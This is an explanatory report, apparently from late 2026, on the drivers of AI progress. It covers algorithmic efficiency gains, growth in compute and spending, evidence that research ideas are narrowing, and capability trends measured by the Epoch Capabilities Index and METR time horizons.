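Compute-equivalent gain also misses some valuable inventions. Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of better model designs was to make very large training runs possible. A technique that keeps a month-long run from failing might save no compute in an hour-long experiment.

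### Improvements that held up, and ones that shrank

Public speed records for training a model to the level of GPT-2 are good evidence that improvements can accumulate. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithmic progress with cutting the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Record holders publish their code, so the next competitor can start from the fastest version, and a change that only duplicates an earlier one won't set a new record.

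Gains measured this way multiply by arithmetic. If one change cuts a 60-minute run to 40 minutes and the next cuts it to 30, the gains are 1.5 and 1.33, and their product is the total gain of 2. The shortfall from 21.7 to 7.9 is consistent with this, because it arose from measuring each part separately. Separate tests can overstate what a combination will achieve even when each new part still helps.

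The 700-fold record is much larger than any gain Gundlach and colleagues measured for changes since 2017. Some of the difference may come from faster chips, or from software that uses chips more efficiently, which saves time without reducing FLOP. Competitors also tune everything for one small model. Still, the record is some evidence that many small changes can add up to more than a test of a few parts would show.

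In an older example, from 2017, DeepMind researchers combined six published improvements to DQN, a program that had learned to play Atari games, and called the result Rainbow. Its median score across 57 games was 223% of a human player's, compared with 79% for the original DQN and 164% for the best of the earlier improved versions. Two of the six improvements made little difference to the median when either was removed, so some of the gains overlapped even in this successful combination.

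Other improvements have failed to transfer. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a single code base. Most made no meaningful difference, and many of the useful ones were minor or came from people who had worked in that code base. A method's success can depend partly on the software and settings its inventors used.

Claimed gains also shrink when researchers tune the older method as carefully as the new one. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared AdamW with a range of newer optimisers in this way. Some developers had claimed that their optimisers trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW. The best, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. DeepSeek still chose Muon to train most of V4-Pro, which is more than a thousand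 times larger than the largest of those models.

AdamW's advantage is uncertain too. AdamW largely replaced an optimiser called SGD, but another 2025 study found that, with the right settings, SGD nearly matched Adam, AdamW's near-identical predecessor. Gundlach and colleagues used that study's recommended settings for SGD and still found that SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW.

Some improvements might even become harmful as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, claims that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best to filter nothing. If so, the 12-fold gain from data in Patel and Han's small models may not carry over to the largest ones. Patel and Han raise a similar possibility, since large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

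Small experiments are therefore an unreliable way to choose techniques. They can make a technique look more useful than it will be at full size, or less useful, as with the Transformer. Forethought argues that larger training runs make scale-dependent improvements much easier to notice. In its view, if nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by a wide margin.

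## How much of the progress was bought with money and chips?

If many efficiency gains appear only in ever larger training runs, AI's growth may be due more to accumulated spending than to accumulated ideas. If so, companies used more chips and people each year, and the progress they made roughly matched what they spent. Testing this explanation requires data on those inputs. Most of the data comes from one organisation, Epoch AI, which estimates figures that developers seldom publish.

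### Training compute before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* finds that growth in training compute jumped across its full set of 123 milestone systems, much as it did among record-setters. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, or grew about 1.5-fold a year, roughly the pace of Moore's Law. From 2010 to 2022, the compute of ordinary systems doubled every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3-fold a year, much faster than chips improved. A separate group of very large systems began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Companies gave these systems 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of the time, and the group's compute doubled every 9.9 months. The researchers picked the group's 16 members by intuition and found a statistical rule for the choice afterwards, so the group's slower growth may be noise.

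Other early estimates varied widely. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months, using 15 systems. A 2021 analysis found a doubling time of more than two years, because it put GPT-3's compute at only 1.5 times that of AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system from 2017. Epoch AI later listed a far lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, which makes GPT-3's compute nearly 480 times as large.

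The compute used by the 428 notable models on that list has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 (an accompanying regression gives 4.7, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2). AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012 and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. That is a billionfold increase in under 13 years, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, also gives fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020.

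The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. The list stops in September 2025, and in July 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Outsiders can't confirm whether any closed model from 2026 reached that level, and Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce.

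Higher spending explains most of the growth in training compute. Compute grows about 5-fold a year and training costs rise about 3.5-fold, which leaves a factor of about 1.43 for everything else (5 ÷ 3.5). That is close to the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured separately for the years since 2023. With flat budgets, training compute would have grown about 1.5-fold a year, almost exactly its rate before 2010.

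### Staff, chips and revenue

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a 17-fold increase in two years.

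Other inputs have grown more slowly. The staff and revenue figures below come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the rest from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | About 4-fold | 2024 and 2025 |
| Revenue of AI companies | About 3-fold | Recent years |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold | 2023–2025 |
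| Computing power of new AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | Since 2023 |

The staff figures count all employees, not just researchers. Chip sales had grown about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth is slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowdown may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

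The dollar figures are less reliable because they are estimates and projections, not audited accounts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, while its revenue was around $3.7 billion, based on reports by journalists who saw documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses "optimistic" company projections, reported by The Information in December 2025, of $4.5 billion in revenue and about $9.7 billion in expenses for the year.

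Epoch AI estimates industry-wide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Most of the resulting compute probably goes to uses other than the leading developers' models.

### The investment loop

AI companies can afford these inputs partly because earlier models succeeded. When a company releases a better model, customers pay to use it. Investors see the sales and put in money because they expect later models to earn much more. The company spends this revenue and investment on researchers and chips, which it uses to produce the next model.

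Each round takes time because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the ones where AI directly speeds up research.

Whether the loop compounds depends on how much extra revenue a larger budget brings. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a model, earns $12 billion from it, and keeps putting all its revenue into the next one. If revenue rises in proportion to spending, its budgets in billions are 10, 12, 14.4 and 17.3, and continue to compound at 20% a round. If revenue rises only with the square root of spending, they are 10, 12, 13.1 and 13.8, and never pass 14.4, even though the company still reinvests everything it earns.

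AI companies spend far more than they earn. By the figures above, Anthropic's 2025 revenue covered about 46% of its expenses, and OpenAI's 2024 revenue covered a little over half of what it spent on compute alone. Cunningham and colleagues say that most of these budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue.

Money raised on expectations can disappear faster than money earned from customers. If investors expect a company's revenue to triple every year for three years, they expect it to reach 27 times its current level. If they then decide it will only double each year, they expect it to reach eight times that level. Their forecast for the third year has fallen by 70%, though the company hasn't lost any customers. If they stopped investing altogether, a company in Anthropic's 2025 position would have to cut its expenses by more than half. The same loop would then work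 in reverse, with a smaller budget delaying the next model and weakening sales.

If AI's own success paid for the chips, then the spending was partly a result of progress and not just an outside cause of it. But a feedback loop that depends on investors' optimism is much more fragile than one that depends on knowledge, because a company that loses its funding keeps its knowledge of how to train a Transformer.

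### Most of the compute goes to experiments

Developers also use compute to find and test ideas. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The largest of those runs was probably for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for it over 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. At $2 per chip per hour, running 60,000 chips for 120 days would have cost about $350 million.

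The other 90% paid for basic research, trial runs at various sizes, model-generated training text, and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

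A company that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's doesn't. Without its Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would also be about 12%, which Denain and Wu consider a lower bound. Copying also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's methods would have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the rival moved further ahead.

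Counting only final training runs can therefore give the wrong impression of how inputs are changing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but the total cost of developing GPT-5 was probably higher, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research and development spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Some algorithmic innovations need little compute. In a 2025 study, Peter Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. But among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year.

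It is hard to divide the credit between ideas and compute because each depends on the other. Suppose a company spends $10 million on experiments and finds a method that halves the cost of a $500 million training run. An efficiency study would credit the $250 million saving to the idea, but the company might never have found the method without the experiments. Similarly, the extra chips would have been worth much less if nobody had worked out how to train one model on 60,000 of them at once.

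### Output per unit of input

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023, while training compute grew roughly ten-million-fold. Efficiency therefore doubled about 14 times and compute about 23 times, so compute accounts for about 62% of the combined doublings. Its share may be higher, because some of the efficiency gains depend on scale.

Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year over the same period, the third year's gain took 25 times as much compute as the first year's, and the number of points gained per FLOP fell by 80% a year.

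This may be less bad than it sounds, because an ECI point has no fixed value. The latest 14 points may be worth far more to customers than the 14 before them, just as the last few degrees of warming matter most when melting ice. The trend in revenue is also more favourable. If a company's revenue triples each year while its computing capacity quadruples, as the rough figures in the table suggest, revenue per unit of capacity falls by only 25% a year.

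Cunningham and colleagues assume that in research on methods, efficiency and research inputs (staff and compute combined) have both roughly tripled each year. On those figures, each doubling of efficiency took about twice as much research effort as the last, even though the steady tripling looks like compounding. In computer chips, each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the last.

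The growth equation gives a rough idea of what would have happened with fixed inputs. The table assumes that researchers don't duplicate each other's work and that AI does none of the research. Its second row uses Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold yearly gain, including post-training.

| Yearly efficiency gain while inputs triple | Implied elasticity | Total gain after five years, inputs still tripling | Total gain after five years, inputs fixed |
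|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0 | 243-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 10-fold | About 0.5 | 100,000-fold | About 50-fold |

On either estimate, growing inputs are what kept the yearly gain steady.

These figures are crude, since the threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and the staff figures start in 2023. The ideas still matter, because companies buy so many chips only because deep learning keeps producing better models with them.

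### Power, memory and capital

OpenAI's power use has been tripling each year. If that continued, the company would need about 51 gigawatts at the end of 2028, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. All the world's AI compute drew "tens of gigawatts" in July 2026, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But local opposition to new data centres is growing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

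Processors also need fast memory. If each of the 1.6 trillion weights in DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes one byte, the model fills 1,600 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights takes 20 chips. A shortage of memory chips can therefore limit AI even when there are enough processors, which a measure of calculations alone doesn't capture. Epoch AI reported in a November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

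Developers have also increased training compute by running the same chips for longer. The length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, partly because the field moves so quickly, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

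The leading developers also can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips forever. If they used 40% of all AI compute and quadrupled their use every year while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would use 64% after one year and need 102% after two. Epoch AI concludes that scaling can continue only if the whole industry builds faster, which at close to $1 trillion a year would require "dramatic economic changes".

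Even the richest companies are running short of spare cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. If the cost of a leading training run started at $350 million in 2024 and grew 3.5-fold a year, one would cost more than $600 billion in 2030.

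*Trends in AI* projects that the growth in compute and costs will continue through 2030. It seems optimistic to expect spending to grow that much, since by 2030 one training run would cost well over half of what the whole industry now invests in a year. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at their recent rate, training compute would increase about sevenfold in five years, compared with about 3,000-fold on the current trend.

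## Does each breakthrough use up the variety of ideas the next one needs?

If companies can't keep adding chips and staff so quickly, AI progress will depend more on new ideas, and the success of deep learning may be reducing their supply. If most inventions combine existing ideas, a field where everyone pursues one approach has fewer ideas to combine. For example, abandoning half of 100 distinct ideas would cut the number of possible pairs by about three quarters, from 4,950 to 1,225.

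Lu and colleagues argue that breakthroughs in AI tend to reduce the variety of ideas available for the next ones. In most theories of growth, they point out, discovery is difficult because of the ideas themselves, and only the number of researchers matters. But the same number of researchers will explore fewer directions if they all work on one approach. They compare AI to Tasmania, whose people lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing over several thousand years after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Models attribute the loss to having too few people to learn from. AI has an enormous community, but its members may increasingly be learning the same things from each other.

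The history of deep learning makes this worry plausible. If the researchers who kept working on neural networks in the 1990s had given up too, there might have been nobody to build AlexNet in 2012. The next breakthrough could also depend on something that hardly anyone studies today.

### Seven million papers

Lu and colleagues analysed 7.18 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took ten keywords from each abstract, using a standard formula that favours words common in that abstract but rare in others. For each year, they counted how many papers had each keyword and calculated the Gini coefficient of those counts. The coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, is zero if every keyword is equally common and close to one if a few keywords dominate.

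The Gini coefficient stayed flat until 2017, even during the deep learning boom that began in 2012, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. A field of 100 papers, each with one of four keywords, would show the same rise if the number of papers per keyword changed from 10, 19, 30 and 41 to 6, 18, 30 and 46. The least popular topic would lose four of its ten papers, so the narrowing is substantial, but the field hasn't concentrated on a single subject.

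Other measures moved in the same direction:

| Measure | 2017 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of attention (Gini) | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Inequality of citations (Gini) | 0.60 | Slightly below a peak of 0.69 |
| AI's share of computer science papers | 40% | Over 55% |
| Peer reviewers' confidence, out of 5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The fall in reviewers' confidence may mean that many newcomers are arriving and that reviewers increasingly receive papers outside their expertise. However, ICLR is the only conference on the study's list with reviews dated before 2021, so the changing mix of conferences may explain part of the fall.

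The study also tracked researchers' moves between AI, computer systems and theory, based on where each person published most in a given year. About 54% of the 918,862 moves since 1990 were into AI, but this figure doesn't isolate the years after the Transformer. The other 46% includes moves out of AI, but even if all of them were, moves in would still outnumber moves out by about 70,000. The study also counts fuzzy logic, spam detection and route planning for robots as AI, so a move into AI isn't necessarily a move into deep learning.

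Lu and colleagues describe the people who switch to AI as mid-career, but in their model the chance of switching peaks 31.8 years after a researcher's first paper, or at about age 57 for someone who first published at 25.

### Rising ceilings, steeper declines

To find out whether the field was running out of ideas, the study treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It "dies" after failing this test three years in a row, but can return later. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then declined each time. AI gained more new nouns from these breakthroughs than the rest of computer science, where the share of new nouns fell below its pre-2012 level.

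The study borrows the idea of carrying capacity from ecology. Rabbits on an island multiply quickly at first, but their numbers level off at the population the island can feed. Lu and colleagues fitted a curve of this shape to the number of active ideas before 2012, from 2012 to 2017 and after 2017. They also let the curve fall by a fixed percentage each year once the field was saturated. With a hypothetical ceiling of 10,000 ideas and a decline of 3% a year, about 8,600 would remain after five years.

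Each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of active ideas, but the number later fell below that ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Since large language models took off in 2022, it has started to bend downward before reaching its new ceiling. The study's explanation is that a bigger breakthrough captures more of the field's attention and leaves less variety for its successor.

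Structural biology, which studies the shapes of molecules, shows a similar cycle. New ideas surged and then declined as cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, became a standard method. A smaller surge followed the first appearance in 2018 of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But the number of active ideas grew much more than the number of new ones. According to the study, this is probably because AlphaFold solved structures that researchers had long failed to solve, which revived work that had nearly stopped. If so, a breakthrough can also replenish a field's ideas.

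Lu and colleagues warn that attempts to fix peer review could narrow the field further. Several large conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation of 100 scientists, five submit about 20 papers a round and the others about two each. The accepted papers match the tastes of those five more closely as reviewing duties depend more strongly on the number of papers submitted. The simulated reviewers give much more weight to taste than to quality. Lu and colleagues present the result as an illustration, not a prediction.

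### What the nouns can't show

The study is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Its most striking claim, that each decline is steeper than the last, rests on little data. Each curve has six adjustable numbers, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has at most six yearly counts. A curve that flexible can fit almost anything, so a good fit is weak evidence of a ceiling.

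The latest downturn is even less certain. A noun from 2025 can qualify only if it recurs in 2026, but the data stop in December 2025, so counts for the last year or two may be too low. Lu and colleagues also say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion.

Nouns are also a rough substitute for ideas. Computer scientists used the word "attention" long before anyone built a network around it, so the Transformer's central technique probably wouldn't have counted as a new idea. "Covid" would have counted in 2020, although it isn't an advance in computing. The study found the same cycles with noun phrases, which can capture a term such as "residual connection". But neither method distinguishes a technique that halves training costs from one that does nothing.

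A topic's share of papers can also fall while its number of papers grows. If the field with four keywords doubled to 200 papers, a 6% share would give the least popular topic 12 papers, up from 10. Researchers' attention would be more concentrated, but every topic would have more people working on it. Growth in the field can't explain a fall in the number of active nouns, so the doubts about those counts are especially important.

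The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that the Transformer caused the narrowing. The Transformer paper came out in June 2017, too late to influence most of that year's research. The published charts use three-year averages, which can make a change appear to start earlier than it did. Vision researchers had also been converging on deep learning since 2012, and other fields were following.

Concentration may also be efficient. When thousands of laboratories train similar networks, one group's better optimiser or faster chip software can help all of them. If they used a hundred unrelated designs, most improvements would help only a few laboratories. Lu and colleagues accept that convergence can be efficient while an approach is still producing results, but they question whether enough variety will remain when it stops.

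### Earlier evidence of narrowing

The first large study of this question, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020), found that the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. The researchers used software to sort AI papers from an online preprint archive into several hundred topics. Their measure of diversity combined how evenly the papers were spread across topics with how different those topics were from each other.

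Deep learning seems to have broadened AI research at first, as people tried it on language, medicine, security and robots. Topics related to symbolic methods became less prominent over the same period. Klinger and colleagues also found that research involving companies was less diverse but more influential than academic research. They argue that companies have good reasons to improve the leading design, while the benefits of preserving alternatives go mostly to others.

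Koch and Peterson reach a harsher conclusion in their history of benchmarks, which calls the result an "epistemic monoculture".

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

If success narrows research in general, other sciences should also show signs of it. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. They scored each paper using the papers that followed it in the next five years:

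score = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If F is 30, B is 10 and R is 60, the paper scores (30 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.2. A high score means researchers stopped needing the earlier work.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden about 972,000 papers with this score from the charts, although the averages still included them. In a sample of 100 papers with a score of 1 and no recorded references, 93 had references in the original document.

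Suppose that properly recorded papers always average 0.03, but 10% of entries have a false score of 1. The average across all entries is then 0.127. If better record-keeping cuts the false scores to 2%, the average falls to about 0.05, even though science hasn't changed. When Holst and colleagues removed the perfect scores from the original data, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

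Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that even with those papers removed, average disruptiveness in the critics' own data fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. The critics' statistical model also shows a fall of 0.082 in the score, nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. Park and colleagues added that about a fifth of the critics' records weren't research, including obituaries, *For Dummies* guides and Dr. Seuss books, which don't cite anything.

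Nature published the criticism and the reply on the same day in August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. By then the critics had softened their claim to say that faulty data "can partially drive" the measured decline, according to the published title given by their university, VUB (2026). *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that the two sides still disagree about whether the critics reconstructed the original dataset correctly. Some decline probably remains, but its size depends heavily on which records and which version of the score researchers use. In *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?*, Bentley, Borycz and colleagues (2023) adjusted the score for the growth in publishing and found that it had been roughly flat for fifty years, with a modest rise since 2000.

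Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some don't use citations, including one that compared the features of car models. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the paper's five authors, so it isn't an independent assessment. Its evidence on AI is mixed. One study found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that AI patents had become less disruptive over two decades. A third, on science as a whole, found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, although the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same while the number of ordinary papers grew greatly.

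A low disruption score doesn't mean that progress has stopped. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue that the score mostly shows whether a paper replaces its most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles. Work that builds on earlier results without replacing them will score low. If AI advances are building blocks, many excellent AI papers should have low scores.

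### Do breakthroughs need distant ideas?

The exhaustion argument assumes that variety leads to breakthroughs. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, tested this on 41 million papers, measuring how unusual each paper's combination of cited journals was. Papers that joined distant fields tended to be less disruptive, across disciplines, periods and team sizes. Alan Turing's founding paper on computation, for example, had only seven references, all to mainstream logic and mathematics.

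Highly disruptive papers also tended to stay close to the work they replaced. About 52% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% expected by chance. Li and colleagues conclude that combining distant ideas usually extends the leading approach, while breakthroughs replace it by solving the same problem better.

This result partly follows from the definition of disruption. If a paper joins two fields and its readers go on citing both, it scores low however valuable it is. The study also compared early and published versions of 3,382 papers and found that versions with more unusual references were less disruptive. But in the study's example, the early version had 18 references and the published version had 33. A longer list alone lowers the score, because later authors have more chances to cite something on it.

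If the finding is right, AI needs variety among rival methods for the same task more than variety across distant subjects. AlexNet was one such rival method. Language models could be harmed a lot if nobody worked on alternatives to the Transformer, whereas a decline in database research may do them little harm.

Deep learning could also have helped researchers in other sciences combine distant ideas by finding connections they would have missed. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, found little sign of this in the health sciences. Papers that used deep learning cited fewer unfamiliar pairs of journals, though they received more citations on average and their citation counts varied more. Bianchini and colleagues think researchers were mainly using it to cope with the amount of knowledge in their own specialties.

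That study came before ChatGPT. It also can't show that deep learning caused the difference, since researchers with narrow, data-rich problems may have been the first to adopt it. Other tools have had the opposite effect. Bianchini and colleagues mention research on Microsoft's Kinect, a game controller whose software tracks people's movements automatically. Scientists' research became more varied when they began using it for motion data.

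### Exhaustion or a successful approach?

AI systems have kept improving as research has narrowed. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is still rising nine years after the narrowing began. So the loss of variety, if it is real, hasn't yet stopped progress. But companies also greatly increased their spending, which may have made up for a shortage of ideas, as extra researchers did in chip development.

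The gaps between breakthroughs haven't grown either. AlexNet came out in 2012, the Transformer in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. But three events are too few to establish a trend, and ChatGPT runs on a Transformer, so it didn't depend on a rival approach having survived.

We'd expect fewer new nouns, more papers on the same topics and lower disruption scores if a field were running out of ideas, but also if its researchers were improving something that works, which the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science. More studies of these trends won't show which explanation is right.

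The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the leading approach stops improving despite more chips and researchers. If the field has kept enough variety, some researchers will already have a promising alternative, and others will switch to it within a few years, as vision researchers did after 2012. If it hasn't, the alternatives will be missing or badly underdeveloped, and progress will stay slow even when companies are willing to pay for something new.

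Researchers could test for exhaustion without waiting for a general slowdown by comparing areas of AI where almost everyone adopted the Transformer with areas that kept several competing methods. Staff and computing power should have grown at similar rates in the areas compared. If exhaustion is real, the concentrated areas should make quick gains at first, then need more and more research for each further gain and take longer to find a replacement for the Transformer. The test would require measuring what systems can do and the resources used in research, because counts of words and citations don't measure either.

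## Has AI progress been speeding up?

Models usually go from failing a benchmark to nearly full marks within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test covers the whole period since GPT-4. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale, or measure the length of the tasks models can complete. On both measures, progress sped up in 2024. It is harder to tell whether progress has kept speeding up since then, partly because the answer depends on the unit used to measure it.

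### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. If enough pupils have taken both papers, a statistician can work out how much harder one is and put everybody on the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to models and benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

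C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The two benchmarks below both have a difficulty of 145.4. In WeirdML, models write code for unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
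|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores together. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, as Ho and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper behind the index, so nothing in it forces scores to rise over time. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about ability.

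The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other scores move slightly whenever Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. Gemini 3 Pro went from 154.0 to 153.1 between two editions, so a lead of one point means little. Training models for particular benchmarks would inflate the index.

### The record since GPT-4

Each of these models had the highest score when it came out, though the list leaves out some other record holders.

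| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

By 17 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

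To check whether the pace had changed, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a break, to the 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the break, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The rate therefore increased by about 85%, which Epoch AI reports as 90% in its summary.

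The increase is fairly well established, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for the later rate runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also compared the two-line fit only with a single straight line, not with a smooth curve that bends upward.

Since then the rate has hardly changed. The rise of 14 points a year since September 2024 follows a straight line, according to Epoch AI. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Extending the second period to GPT-6 Astra raises its rate to about 16, but one model released a few weeks earlier or later could account for the difference.

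### Measuring progress in hours

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a unit that is easier to picture: the time a task takes a skilled person. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is called the model's time horizon. For example, a model that completes 80% of the tasks that take a person half an hour, 50% of those that take two hours and 20% of those that take eight has a time horizon of two hours. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, so the model itself may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

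In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version of its estimates, based on more tasks. The rates of growth depend heavily on the starting date:

| Models released since | Horizon doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

In March METR corrected its calculations, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If the newest models lost the full 20% and those from early 2024 lost nothing, the 89-day doubling time would lengthen to about 93 days.

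The lack of long tasks is a bigger problem. METR (2026) notes in its February progress report that the tasks used for the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR can estimate a two-hour horizon well because a model at that level passes many of these tasks and fails many others. But if a model passes almost all of them, its horizon could be 16 hours or 60, and the estimate depends on a few failures on the longest tasks.

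The uncertainty was already large in 2025. On the older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4 hours. The top of that interval is three and a half doublings above the bottom, or most of a year's progress even at the fastest rate in the table.

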